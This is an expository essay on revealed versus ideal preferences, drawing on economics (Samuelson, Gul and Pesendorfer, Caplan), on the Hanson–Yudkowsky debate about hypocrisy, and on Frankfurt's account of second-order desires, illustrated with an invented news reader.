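# Idealised and revealed preferences: whether people hold ideals of themselves beyond what they want

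## What people choose, what they want and who they wish to be

Economists use "revealed preference" for the ranking of options that would explain a person's choices. Psychologists use "ideal preference" for what that person, as she is now, would ideally like to want or choose. The two often differ, as when people choose one thing and wish they were the kind of person who chose another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this dissatisfaction shows. Some take it as a sign that people hold ideals of themselves that are not part of their choices or their present desires. Others think ordinary desires, some of them in conflict, explain it well enough.

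Ruth, an invented reader of the news, opens an app on her phone most evenings, passes over a long report on her city's housing budget and clicks on a story about an actor's divorce. She enjoys it, but afterwards she wishes she were someone who read careful reporting. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, had readers much like her in mind when they built a system for recommending articles. For each article, they asked people "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" Ruth could give the divorce story a high score on the first question and a low score on the second without contradicting herself. She is not unusual if Wheeler and DeMarree (2019), in *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies*,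 are right that, for a typical thing, nearly half of people want a different attitude from the one they have.

Ruth's clicks show a revealed preference for gossip over reporting. If a colleague asks what she likes to read and she answers "serious journalism", that is her stated preference, meaning what she says she wants or would choose. She may be lying, or the colleague may have asked in a way that invited that answer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) lists both among the known faults of asking people. "Stated" describes how an observer learns of a preference, so a stated preference can concern almost anything. Khambatta and colleagues got both of their scores by asking, so what they call an "actual" preference is a report of a present desire, and a click is separate evidence.

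Her ideal preference is what an honest and self-aware Ruth would report in answer to the "ideally" question. It overlaps with a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Ruth has one if she wants gossip to lose its appeal. But she might simply like to read the housing report and not care whether gossip still tempts her while she does it, and then she has an ideal preference about her choices and no second-order desire at all. Her ideal self is wider again. It is the person she would like to be, as she now pictures that person: patient with long articles, say, and able to follow a council meeting. (Psychologists who work on self-discrepancy theory compare this picture with the self a person thinks she has.)

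None of this implies that Ruth is weak-willed. Philosophers use the word akrasia for acting against one's own judgement about what is best to do. Ruth is akratic if she thinks, as she clicks, that the housing report would be better to read tonight. But she may think that reading about a divorce is the better choice when she is tired at eleven in the evening, and still wish she were a different sort of reader.

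An idealised preference, as distinct from an ideal preference, is what a person would want under improved conditions. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), requires the person to deliberate thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Ruth actually has her ideal preference this evening, while her idealised preference is what a hypothetical Ruth would want under those conditions. *Preferences* concedes that there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's idealised preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances.

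The preferences a person wishes she had can differ from those she would have if she were fully informed. Suppose Ruth wishes she preferred careful reporting to gossip because she thinks it would make her a better voter. With full information, she might learn that it would never change her vote, and that gossip is most of what she and her sister talk about on Sundays, and lose that wish. Or she might want something she has never pictured, such as giving up the news and learning Portuguese. It is also unclear which conditions count as improved for forming preferences. Franklin and colleagues point out that a taste for calm reflection is itself a preference about preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

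### How choices reveal a ranking

Many economists once explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, and derived preferences from the amounts of pleasure on offer. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure those amounts, so social scientists should use only rankings, which show that a person prefers one option to another but not by how much. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to start again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and to define preference by choice, so that the theory of the consumer would need no reference to mental states. An observer can see the price of bread, a shopper's budget and what the shopper buys without being able to see how the shopper feels about bread.

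Samuelson replaced pleasure with a rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person chooses X when she could have had Y, she never chooses Y when X is also on offer. Suppose that on Monday the app shows Ruth the divorce story and the housing report, and she picks the divorce story. On Tuesday it shows her the same two pieces and a crossword. She can pick the divorce story again, or the crossword, without breaking the axiom. Picking the housing report would break it, because no ranking that places one of the two pieces above the other explains both choices.

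Samuelson wrote the rule for shoppers, so "could have had" meant "could have afforded". The rule compares two bundles of goods at a time, so it allows circular choices. A person might choose gossip over reporting, reporting over the crossword and the crossword over gossip, without ever reversing any one of those choices. According to lecture notes by the economist Isaac, Hendrik Houthakker solved this problem in 1950 with his strong axiom, which rules out circles of any length. Houthakker proved that a consumer's purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when some well-behaved ranking could have produced them. Sydney Afriat later showed how to build such a ranking, in the form of a utility function, from a finite list of purchases and prices.

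These theorems guarantee that some ranking fits a consistent record of choices, but leave open whether the buyer thought in anything like that way. If Ruth clicks on gossip every night for a year, she satisfies the weak axiom, and her nightly wish does not appear in the data. Yet a sensible person can break the axiom. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but on the next visit he leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about the evening from the extra option. An economist can keep the axiom by treating tea offered beside cocaine as a different option from tea offered alone. But to know that this description is right, she has to know something about what the visitor believes and cares about, which is the kind of knowledge Samuelson had hoped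 to do without.

Scholars still dispute what a preference is. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes two views. Behaviourists regard preferences as merely constructs that redescribe behaviour, while mentalists regard them as real but unobserved, much as physicists regard electrons. For a behaviourist, "Ruth prefers gossip to reporting" summarises the fact that she chooses gossip when reporting is available. For a mentalist, it describes a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes that choice.

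Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out the two usual arguments against the behaviourist view that a preference is just a pattern of choosing. The first is that we can infer preferences from choices only if we already know what the chooser believed. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado, anyone who concludes that he prefers wasabi will predict his next meal badly. The second is that, on this view, preferences can't explain choices, because "she clicked on it because she prefers gossip" would mean only "she clicked on it because she clicks on gossip". Mentalists, who take preferences to be mental states, also point to preferences between things nobody can choose between, such as winning or losing a lottery.

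Behaviourists reply that their claim covers only the technical term in economic models, not everyday talk, and that an economist who wants to forecast demand may have good reason to ignore what happens inside the consumer. Guala rejects both camps and treats preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on belief and may have many different underlying causes. A summary of Ruth's choices may well be enough to predict her next click. But it is a poor tool for finding out whether she holds an ideal, because behaviourists would not count an ideal that never altered her choices as a preference.

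Choices can also conflict with one another. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) argue in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that behaviour comes from true preferences combined with mistakes, inattention and impulse, although economists usually assume that revealed preferences represent a person's true interests. They cite four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 per cent when the company enrolled them unless they objected. The change of default probably did not alter how much the workers cared about old age.

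Timing has a similar effect, which a small model from Beshears and colleagues can illustrate in Ruth's case. Reading the housing report takes her 4 units of effort and gives her 6 units of benefit the next day. She gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. On Sunday, thinking ahead to Wednesday, she counts the effort as 2 and the benefit as 3, so she plans to read it. On Wednesday the effort is immediate and counts as 4, while the benefit still counts as 3, so she clicks on the divorce story instead.

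She reveals one ranking of what to read when asked on Sunday and the opposite ranking on Wednesday. If on Sunday she could block the gossip pages for the coming week, her reading would reflect Sunday's ranking. Such a block is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. Some of what looks like an ideal she doesn't act on may therefore be a choice she would make at another time.

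### Conduct and condition

People can be dissatisfied with their conduct or with their condition. "I broke my word" is a complaint about conduct, because the speaker could have acted differently. "I am forgetful" and "I will die" are complaints about a condition. A forgetful person can keep a diary but never had the choice of a good memory, and nobody has ever had the choice of not dying.

The difference between regretting one's conduct and regretting a condition such as mortality matters because revealed preference needs a set of options. People always have options in how they act, so someone who trusts choices can tell a promise-breaker that he could have kept his word and preferred not to. An observer can learn rather little from choices about whether people want to be mortal. Choices reveal how much people will pay for a safer car, but never whether they would take an endless life. Regret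 about a condition is therefore easier proof that people want more than their choices reveal. It is weaker evidence that they hold an ideal of themselves, since a person can wish not to die without imagining a better person he would like to be. Regret about conduct looks more like the result of an ideal, but a sceptic can ask why the person did not act on it.

Ruth's complaint is partly about her conduct, which is clicking on gossip, and partly about something closer to a condition, which is that gossip attracts her and housing budgets bore her. She did not choose those tastes on any particular evening, though she could perhaps change them over some years. When she wishes she were *someone who* read careful reporting, she may want to act differently or to have different tastes, and the evidence that would bear on her wish depends on which she means.

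### Two questions and four views

The two questions are whether people hold ideals beyond what they want, and what follows for anyone who infers values from behaviour. Economists have done this for decades, and software now does it on a large scale. Franklin and colleagues note that recommender systems model a user's preferences from her past behaviour, and that inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out an agent's goals from its actions, usually assumes that the agent is rational or nearly so. A system that has only Ruth's clicks will infer that she wants more content about divorce.

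"Beyond what they want" can mean beyond what people choose, and Ruth's desire to read reporting, which loses to a stronger desire every night, is enough for that. It can also mean beyond everything people desire, including the desires that lose and their desires about desires, which is a much larger claim. Someone can accept that ideals go beyond choices but deny that they go beyond desires, and the four main views disagree partly about this.

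The most sceptical view is that choices show what people want and that ideals are mostly talk, so Ruth can have her wish without giving anything up, and an observer learns little from it. On a second view, ideals are real and already part of the person. Some who hold this view take ideals to be desires about her desires, and so deny that they go beyond everything she desires, while others take them to be judgements about what is worth wanting and can say that they do. Idealising subjectivists hold that what is valuable for a person is determined by what an idealised version of her would value, which may be something she neither wants nor holds as an ideal today. Philosophers of aspiration, the attempt to acquire a value that one does not yet fully hold or understand, make the boldest of the four claims, that Ruth can already be trying to acquire a love of careful reporting that none of her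 present desires contains.

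## The view that choices show what people want and ideals are mostly talk

Ruth gives up nothing by telling a colleague that she wishes she read more careful reporting, and she may even earn some respect. Reading the housing report would take twenty minutes that she could spend on the divorce story. When her words and actions conflict, people who take choices as the measure of wanting believe her actions, because she gave something up to perform them.

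The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that people often hide what they want out of politeness. He wrote on Econlib (2018) that "I can't come to your party" usually means that the speaker would rather do something else and thinks it rude to say so. He interprets "I can't stop drinking" the same way.

### Whether a large enough incentive would change the behaviour

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, built his argument from the two parts of ordinary consumer theory. A consumer has preferences, and she has a budget constraint, which limits what she can have or do. Flu tightens the constraint, because someone with a fever can't walk as far in a day as she could last week, whatever she wants. Caplan denies that alcoholism works like this. The alcoholic is able to stay sober, but he risks his family and career for drink, so Caplan describes him as having an unusually strong preference for alcohol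 over other goods. (The title refers to Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who argued for over forty years that mental illness is a myth.)

Some cases are hard to sort. People have some control over their heartbeat, but nobody can slow it to ten beats a minute. Caplan proposes a "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If changing someone's incentives changes what they do, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. If even a gun makes no difference, they very probably can't. A short Econlib account of the debate contrasts a diabetic, who can't normalise her insulin levels at gunpoint, with an overeater, who can put down the doughnut.

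Incentives much smaller than a gun often work. Caplan cites studies in which people bought much less of a hard drug when its price rose, and others in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs stopped for a moderate payment. This is good evidence that many of those people could stop.

Critics object that a person who is able to do something may still be held back by more than a preference. In the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, a 2009 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, one reader relayed the point that a man with a broken foot would climb the stairs at gunpoint, and nobody would conclude that his foot was fine. Alexander himself compares Alice, who has diagnoses of depression and attention deficit disorder, with Bob, who has flu. Both would like to work long hours, and both end up tired, distracted and in bed. Alexander doubts that anything in their behaviour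 justifies calling Alice's trouble a preference and Bob's a constraint. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, Caplan replied that flu reduces both his desire to lift weights and the weight he can lift, whereas someone who is "sick of" his job has lost only the desire to work.

By Caplan's test, Ruth could have read the housing report on any night and preferred not to, since a hundred pounds would probably get her to read it tonight. But no sum of money would make her enjoy it tonight, so the same test counts her boredom with housing budgets as a constraint, like the heartbeat. If she wishes she liked careful reporting, her clicks can't show that she turned down the chance to like it.

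In his reply to Alexander, Caplan grants that people often wish they had different preferences and often feel inner conflict and remorse. He denies only that this makes a preference a disease. Judas betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself, and Caplan asks why anyone who would not call Judas ill should call a remorseful alcoholic ill.

### What an observer needs in order to overrule a choice

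Suppose an editor who works on Ruth's app decides that she would be better off with the housing report, and hides the divorce story. He can't justify this by her choices, because she chooses the divorce story. He needs another standard of what is good for her, and defenders of choice ask where he got it and why Ruth should accept it.

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue against colleagues who wanted to rebuild economics on psychology and brain science. They say that ordinary welfare economics takes people's preferences as given and uses them to judge how well economic institutions perform. In their view, anyone who uses a different standard is telling a person to change her preferences, or telling someone in authority to step in on her behalf, which they call "a form of social activism". In slides for a talk, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer describes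 the economist's notion of welfare as a definition, not a theory. Evidence can't disprove a definition, so a critic can only offer another one.

Critics have proposed well-being as the measure of welfare. According to Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008), most proposals for handling choices that don't fit the standard theory equate the two. But an editor who used that measure would still be deciding for Ruth what counts as her welfare, since she may care more about being well informed than about feeling well.

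Gul and Pesendorfer also want economists to test their theories on choices alone. They argue that a theory inspired by brain scans adds something only if it predicts new behaviour, which economists can check against what people choose. The economist Noah Smith replies with an example from finance in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015). Returns on shares are slightly predictable over long periods. This could be because investors' willingness to bear risk changes over time, or because they have irrational expectations. Prices alone can't show which, but a survey of investors' expectations might. Caplan, who usually favours the evidence of choices, agrees with Smith here. He writes in *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, on his blog Bet On It, that psychologists test the same assumptions economists make about how people judge probabilities, so when the psychologists' subjects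 do badly, that counts against the economists' models.

Smith also denies that choices alone supply a standard of welfare. Somebody must decide whether to add up everyone's satisfaction with equal weights or to look only at the worst-off person, and no record of purchases can settle that. His objection concerns whole societies, but a similar problem can arise with one person. On Sunday Ruth plans to read the report, but on Wednesday she clicks on gossip, so an economist who wants to respect her choices has to decide which one to respect.

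The argument from choice is a good warning to people who want to improve Ruth. But it is not evidence that she has no ideal, because an economist who defines her welfare by her choices has only decided what to measure.

### Choosing what to choose from

When people are unhappy with their own choices, Gul and Pesendorfer look for evidence of it in other choices those people make. Their *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) describes a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. If she books a vegetarian restaurant to keep the burger out of reach, she has chosen a menu, and an observer can see that choice without asking how she feels.

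Economists had already studied choices between menus, but only for people who wanted longer ones. Pesendorfer gives the example of someone waiting for the result of a lottery, who would buy an expensive car if she won and nothing if she lost, and so wants to keep both options open. A consumer with no uncertainty and no temptations doesn't care how long the menu is, because she takes the best thing on it and ignores the rest. So if a diner strictly prefers a menu with only salad to one with salad and a burger, the burger must make her worse off in some way, perhaps even when she doesn't eat it.

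To capture this, Gul and Pesendorfer give every dish two scores. The first, u, reflects how she ranks the dish when she can commit herself in advance, and v reflects how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is then

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over the dishes on the menu. At lunch she eats the dish with the highest total of u and v. From that total she loses the pull of the most tempting dish available, whether or not she eats it.

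Suppose that salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only salad is worth 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. A menu with only the burger is worth 4 + 3 − 3 = 4. When both are available, she eats the salad because its total of 10 is higher than the burger's total of 7. Subtracting the burger's v of 3 from the salad's total gives this menu a value of 7. She eats the same lunch as she would have at the vegetarian restaurant, but she is 3 units worse off because she had to resist the burger.

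Now suppose the burger's pull is 8. Its total is 12, more than the salad's 10, so she eats the burger at lunch. The menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only the burger. A menu with only the salad is still worth 10, so in the morning she would have given up as much as 6 units to have the burger taken off the menu.

| Pull of the burger (v) | Value of salad alone | Value of both together | Value of burger alone | What she eats when both are there |
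|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 | Salad |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | Salad |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Salad |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 4 | Burger |

An observer who saw only the lunch in the last row would conclude that she prefers burgers. If the observer had also seen her try to book the vegetarian restaurant, they would know from her choices alone that she was at odds with herself.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's choices between menus fit the formula exactly when they satisfy four conditions. Three are close to the standard conditions in the theory of choice under risk. The new one, set betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then she finds a menu combining them no better than A and no worse than B. Some realistic people would violate this condition. A dieter might resist either of two desserts on its own but give in when faced with both, so she would find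 the combined menu worse than either separate one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation could build up in this way, but they exclude it to stay close to the standard theory.

Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences at breakfast and at lunch, so taking the burger away makes her better off without anyone having to take sides between an earlier and a later self. In the model of Ruth's week, by contrast, blocking the gossip pages helped her Sunday self but hurt her Wednesday self.

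This greatly helps anyone who doubts that people have ideals beyond their preferences. A person can struggle with temptation, give in to it, and restrict her own options in advance, and the theorist can explain all of this with preferences that show up in some choice. The theory can even cover her wish not to crave burgers. If the burger's pull is 3, a pill that removed the craving would raise the value of the full menu from 7 to 10, so she should be willing to give up as much as 3 units for it.

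The formula fits Ruth's wish less well if she wants to love careful reporting for its own sake. Being a different sort of person has value in it only if that gets her better reading or spares her the strain of resisting gossip. Once she has blocked the gossip pages and read the housing report, she has everything the formula counts, but she may still wish the report had interested her. Someone who believes in ideals could also call u, her ranking from a distance, her ideal, and the mathematics would work equally well.

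It is also hard to tell from a choice of menu why someone made it. A man who crosses the road to avoid a charity collector has gone to some trouble to shorten his menu. An economist who applied the formula to him would infer that he finds giving tempting and would rather not give in. That may be true, but he may just want to keep his money without feeling mean. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found, in an experiment on redistribution and in surveys about consequential economic decisions, that methods based on choice mismeasure welfare, even when they use choices between menus. The problem is that choosing can itself bring guilt, pride or anxiety. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that no analysis of welfare relies on choices alone. They think economists can use choices to work out both what people prefer and how they fail to get it if they add some assumptions, but those assumptions have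 to come from somewhere other than the choices.

### Regret as the thing to say

If many people want shorter menus, selling them should be a good business. Caplan predicted in 2007 that it would not be. He wrote on Econlib that year that much talk about self-control reflects social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. He imagines a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. The man gets some pity if he says "I was such a fool!", but people are horrified if he says that he likes whiskey better than his family. He can go on drinking either way, so he may as well say that he was a fool.

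Some academics at Yale were then about to launch stickK, a website where people sign contracts with themselves, known as commitment devices, and lose money if they miss their targets. Caplan expected it to remain a niche product because he thought most drinkers and overeaters don't want to change, at least if changing means being "unpleasantly sober or hungry". When he returned to the subject on Econlib (2014), stickK was advertising about $17 million at stake and 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, which he thought impressive for a start-up but a failure by national standards. A smoker could promise to pay $100 for every pack and take a weekly cheek swab to prove she hadn't smoked. Caplan questions how much she really cares about quitting if she finds the swab too much trouble.

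That is a fair question to ask someone who complains for years and never takes a small step, but stickK's sales figures are weak evidence about everyone else. One reader of the Econlib post pointed to Weight Watchers, a large international company whose customers pay to follow a diet and must step on a scale at its meetings. A reader of the 2007 Econlib post observed that a contract only makes the incentive bigger. An overeater who truly can't stop, despite already having strong reasons to, would be sensible not to sign, because the contract would leave him overweight and poorer.

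Alexander objects that whatever part of the mind wins when a person decides whether to drink may also win when she decides whether to sign up for a commitment device. He is a little hasty, because temptation is often weaker in advance, as it was for Ruth on Sunday. A person who foresees a bad Wednesday therefore has a chance to sign up before it comes. Caplan can reasonably expect some people to do so, but only field evidence on commitment devices can show how many do.

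Caplan's story about the drunk is harder to apply to people who suffer greatly from their regret. Alexander describes an alcoholic who sobers up, goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, gets drunk after one terrible day, and is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself. Someone who was only hiding a fondness for drink would be unlikely to do this. Caplan replies that his story only has to be illuminating in many cases, and that "I have a disease" is such a convenient excuse that heavy drinkers can offer it without feeling that they are deceiving anyone. In 2007 he had claimed that the drinker privately knows he prefers whiskey and pretends otherwise, whereas in this reply the drinker believes what he says.

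### Sincere ideals that make a good impression

The economist Robin Hanson has developed this thought much further than Caplan. He argues that humans evolved to hold high ideals sincerely but to follow them mostly under social pressure. Sincerity helps because people who believe in their own high motives are more convincing to others. They also deceive themselves well enough not to notice how often they fall short. On this account, Ruth really believes she wants to read careful reporting, and she believes it because people think well of someone who does.

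Hanson argued about this with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list in July 2003. In *Why Does Self-Discovery Require a Journey?*, Hanson (2003) named two classic ways to find out what people "really" want, which are to look at what makes them happy or at what they would choose if they were well informed. He proposed telling people the facts briefly and in private, with enough evidence to persuade a neutral observer, then seeing whether they chose status for themselves or the good of their group. He expected most to choose status.

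Yudkowsky guessed the opposite, that most people would choose the good of the group or feel guilty for not choosing it. He thought the guilt showed which way they would move if they could resolve the conflict. He added that briefly informing a person was no test if the facts would overturn her whole view of the world, because one would have to work out her reactions to a series of changes. Hanson answered that he was limiting himself to what people had seen, which included choices by briefly informed people but not choices made after the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

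Yudkowsky pointed out that people die saving children who are not their own. Hanson replied that this is rare, and rarer still when the rescuer knows he will die and can't win approval by it. He asked whether a corporation that keeps polluting while its press office denies it "really wants" not to pollute. Yudkowsky thought that was ordinary lying and declined to describe a corporation as wanting things.

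Yudkowsky then explained why he sided with the ideals. If you asked people what mattered most to them and what kind of person they wanted to be, he said, they would tell you that altruism was the most important part of them, and he saw no reason for a friend to contradict them. The part of a person that deliberates may be weak, but he looked there for the person he wanted to help. Hanson called this the central point of their dispute. He said that someone who looks at a "complex contradictory person" and announces which preferences are the real ones is partly choosing a definition, and ought to give a criterion for that choice. Hanson's demand is reasonable, but it applies equally to someone who announces that the real preferences are the ones behind the actions.

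Three days later, in *The End of Hypocrisy?* (2003), Hanson stopped using the word "want" and asked whether people could become less hypocritical. They could live up to their ideals or lower those ideals to match their conduct. He did not assume that the first would be better, since some people's ideals include racial purity or endless revenge on old enemies. He also thought that ideals vary more between people than actions do.

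Hanson later tied ideals to abstract thinking. In *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he discusses a psychology study in which people were more likely to express their values when they thought abstractly. After exercises that encouraged abstract thought, for example, they were more willing to say they would go out of their way to recycle a phone battery. People who did no exercise gave the same results as people who did exercises in concrete thinking, so Hanson takes concrete thinking to be the normal state. He suggests that people mainly use abstract or "far" thinking to talk and concrete or "near" thinking to get things done. The battery result fits this, but it also fits the idea that people forget what they care about while busy and remember it when they pause to think. Both explanations predict that Ruth will think of the housing report when someone asks about her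 life and forget it when she is choosing what to read.

Hanson's better evidence concerns audiences. In *Toward Honest Ideals*, also on Overcoming Bias, he says he thinks people favour their ideals more in talk than in action, and more when the action demands little, when others can see it and spread the word, and when the people watching matter to them. He quotes a study in which thoughts of finding a mate made women more helpful in public but not in private. He argues that if people simply got distracted from their ideals, the lapses would look more random. This pattern looks like a plan to weigh a good image against the sacrifice it requires. If a company honoured its ideals only when the publicity outweighed the expense, people would call that a cynical strategy, even if its press officers believed what they said.

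Parts of the list prove little. People buy more bread when it is cheap, and nobody concludes from this that they don't want bread. Similarly, if Ruth reads a short report and skips a long one, that doesn't show her ideal is fake. If she read reporting only on trains, where other passengers could see her screen, that would be stronger evidence against it, because a desire to understand the city's budget should not depend on who is looking.

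In *What Hypocrisy Feels Like*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson uses utopia as an example of how hypocrisy feels from the inside. People happily endorse a world of peace, justice and fellowship, but recoil when somebody describes one in detail. He thinks they recoil because they really want to rise above others, and a world at peace gives them fewer chances to do it. But they may just dislike the details. A detailed utopia includes particular houses, meals and neighbours, and a person who wants peace and justice can dislike all of them.

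The philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that an evolutionary account of a motive can correct a person's own understanding of it. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, she gives the example of sexual desire. Humans may have it because it led to children, but many people are very interested in sex and not at all in having children, and they learn nothing from the explanation about what they want. Hanson replies that the explanation accounts for details people can't otherwise explain, such as whom they find attractive. They can both be right. If Ruth admires serious journalism because well-informed people once made good allies, that might explain why she mentions it at parties, and she could still want to understand the housing budget.

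Hanson's theory also fits badly with the rule that actions reveal what people want. He believes that people waste money on medicine to show each other that they care, so he thinks they would like to spend less on it, even though they buy it and praise it. Caplan complained on Econlib (2009) that an adviser who reads people in this way has "virtually unlimited wiggle room". The more people spend on medicine and praise it, the more the adviser can insist that they want to cut back. Hanson replied in the comments that he would offer people deals that got them more of what they wanted, and would not have to explain why the deals worked. If people took the deals and were glad of them, that would be some evidence for his account, but he would have gone well beyond the record of their choices to get it.

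### Two descriptions of the same facts

Alexander once found the cynical account of akrasia plausible but came to think it was empty. *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* compares two theories of a man who drinks and says he wants to stop. In the Naive Theory, he really wants to stop, but something in his unconscious mind hijacks his actions. In the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, but his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts so that he believes otherwise. In both, the conscious mind produces the stated wish to stop and the unconscious mind produces the drinking. Cynics and naive theorists therefore disagree only about which part of his mind has the "real" preference and deserves sympathy.

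This is a strong reply to Hanson, whose hypocrites believe in their ideals. It brings the argument back to Hanson's 2003 remark that calling some preferences "real" is partly a matter of definition. Alexander has more ordinary evidence against Caplan's story of a drunk who knows he prefers whiskey but says otherwise to get pity. Someone who was only pretending to want to change would stop trying when he was alone. Alexander says that he has used techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and that dieters don't bring out the cupcakes as soon as everyone has left the room. He admits that he could be lying about himself to look good, and asks readers whether they have had the same experience. Plenty of them probably have, and if so, at least some regret is more than talk.

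Alexander sides with the Naive Theory because conscious minds can be rational and take morality into account, and he sees no reason to care what unconscious minds think. This is a judgement about which part of a person deserves support, so it adds no new fact that a cynic would have to explain.

### What people would do in other circumstances

The two theories may make different predictions if each has to explain more than current behaviour. A claim about what someone really values should fit what she does now and also predict what she would do in quite different circumstances, if she had other information or expected the people around her to behave differently. This approach, which might be called conditional revealed preference, still infers preferences from conduct, as economists do, but considers a much wider range of conduct.

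Alexander's essay contains a good test case. A wealthy woman belongs to several environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but she drives a car that burns a lot of petrol and is usually too lazy to sort her rubbish. She may just want to look green, as a cynic would say. Or she may care about the environment but think that her own car makes almost no difference, in which case she might gladly give it up as part of a scheme that applied to everybody. Both explanations fit what she has done so far. Suppose she then starts sorting her rubbish and discovers that the city sends it all to the same landfill. She should stop if she cares about the environment, but if she cares about her image, she should carry on until her neighbours find out.

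Her support for higher taxes is less informative than it looks. Hanson pointed out in *The End of Hypocrisy?* that a single vote has almost no consequences for the voter except for how she sees herself, so people can vote for their ideals while giving up very little. He had also noticed that people buy foreign goods but want to ban them when they vote. Her vote would be more revealing if she knew that it would decide the matter and that she would then have to sell the car.

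Asking about changed circumstances also guards against attributing preferences to everything. A commenter on Alexander's essay observed that one could accurately describe a willow as preferring to lean in the direction of the wind. But telling the willow something would not change how it leans. Sam, who ate wasabi because he thought it was avocado, will put down the spoon when he learns what is on it. That response to information is a good reason to say that he has preferences and the willow does not.

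The changes should be fairly modest if anyone is to learn from them. Yudkowsky's later idea of coherent extrapolated volition asks, roughly, what people would want if they knew much more and had thought much longer, but nobody can observe a person in that position. It is easier to find out what Ruth would do if she knew a little more about housing, or if her phone kept no record of what she read. She might stop caring about the report once nobody could know she had read it, or she might get through the first page and keep going if a friend explained how the council raises its money. If she never read any reporting in private, however easy or interesting it became, the sceptic would have a good case that her wish was only talk.

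More often the results will be mixed. A good model of Ruth might correctly predict for years that she will read about housing on quiet Saturday mornings and about divorces at eleven at night. An observer would then know a lot about when she wants each, but he would not know whether she regards her Saturdays as her real self and her late nights as lapses, or thinks both are good ways to spend an hour. To find that out, he would have to ask her and treat her answer as evidence.

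## The view that ideals are desires about desires, or judgements of worth

In Plato's *Republic*, a man called Leontius is walking to Athens when he sees corpses near the executioner. He wants to look at them but is also disgusted, and for a while he struggles, turning away and covering his face. Then he gives in, runs up to the bodies, and angrily tells his eyes to take their fill of the lovely sight.

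Someone who recorded only what Leontius did would conclude that he preferred to look. Socrates, who tells the story, concludes from Leontius's anger at his own desire that anger can fight against appetite, so the two must belong to different parts of the soul. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about what it is to take sides against one's own desire. Harry Frankfurt thought that a person does it by having another desire about the one she opposes, while Gary Watson thought that she does it by judging what is worth doing.

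### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices because a person can want to have different desires.

For Frankfurt, a first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as Ruth's desire to read about the divorce. People have many of these at once, and some never lead to action. A person's will, as he uses the word, is the desire that actually moves her to act.

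Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires with a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to feel the craving but not to take the drug, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the craving starts. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to move them to act, which he calls having a second-order volition. The doctor has no such volition about the craving, but Ruth has one if she wants her faint interest in the housing budget to be what moves her to act tonight.

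The doctor can want a craving that he doesn't have. But Frankfurt points out that nobody can coherently want a desire to move her to act unless she already has that desire. So if Ruth wants her interest in housing to move her to act, she must already have some interest in it, and her ideal adds only a desire about which of her desires should prevail. If she has no interest in housing and just wishes she had, she is like the doctor in wanting a first-order desire she doesn't yet have, although she would be glad to act on it if it came.

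Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical condition and always end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take it and also wants not to, and he wants to act on the second desire. He tries everything he can think of to resist. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone with no second-order volitions. He may also have conflicting desires, and may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults.

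According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The desire to take the drug and the desire to refrain are both literally his, but by wanting the second to win he has sided with it, or "identified" with it. The wanton sides with neither desire, so he doesn't win or lose whichever one moves him to act.

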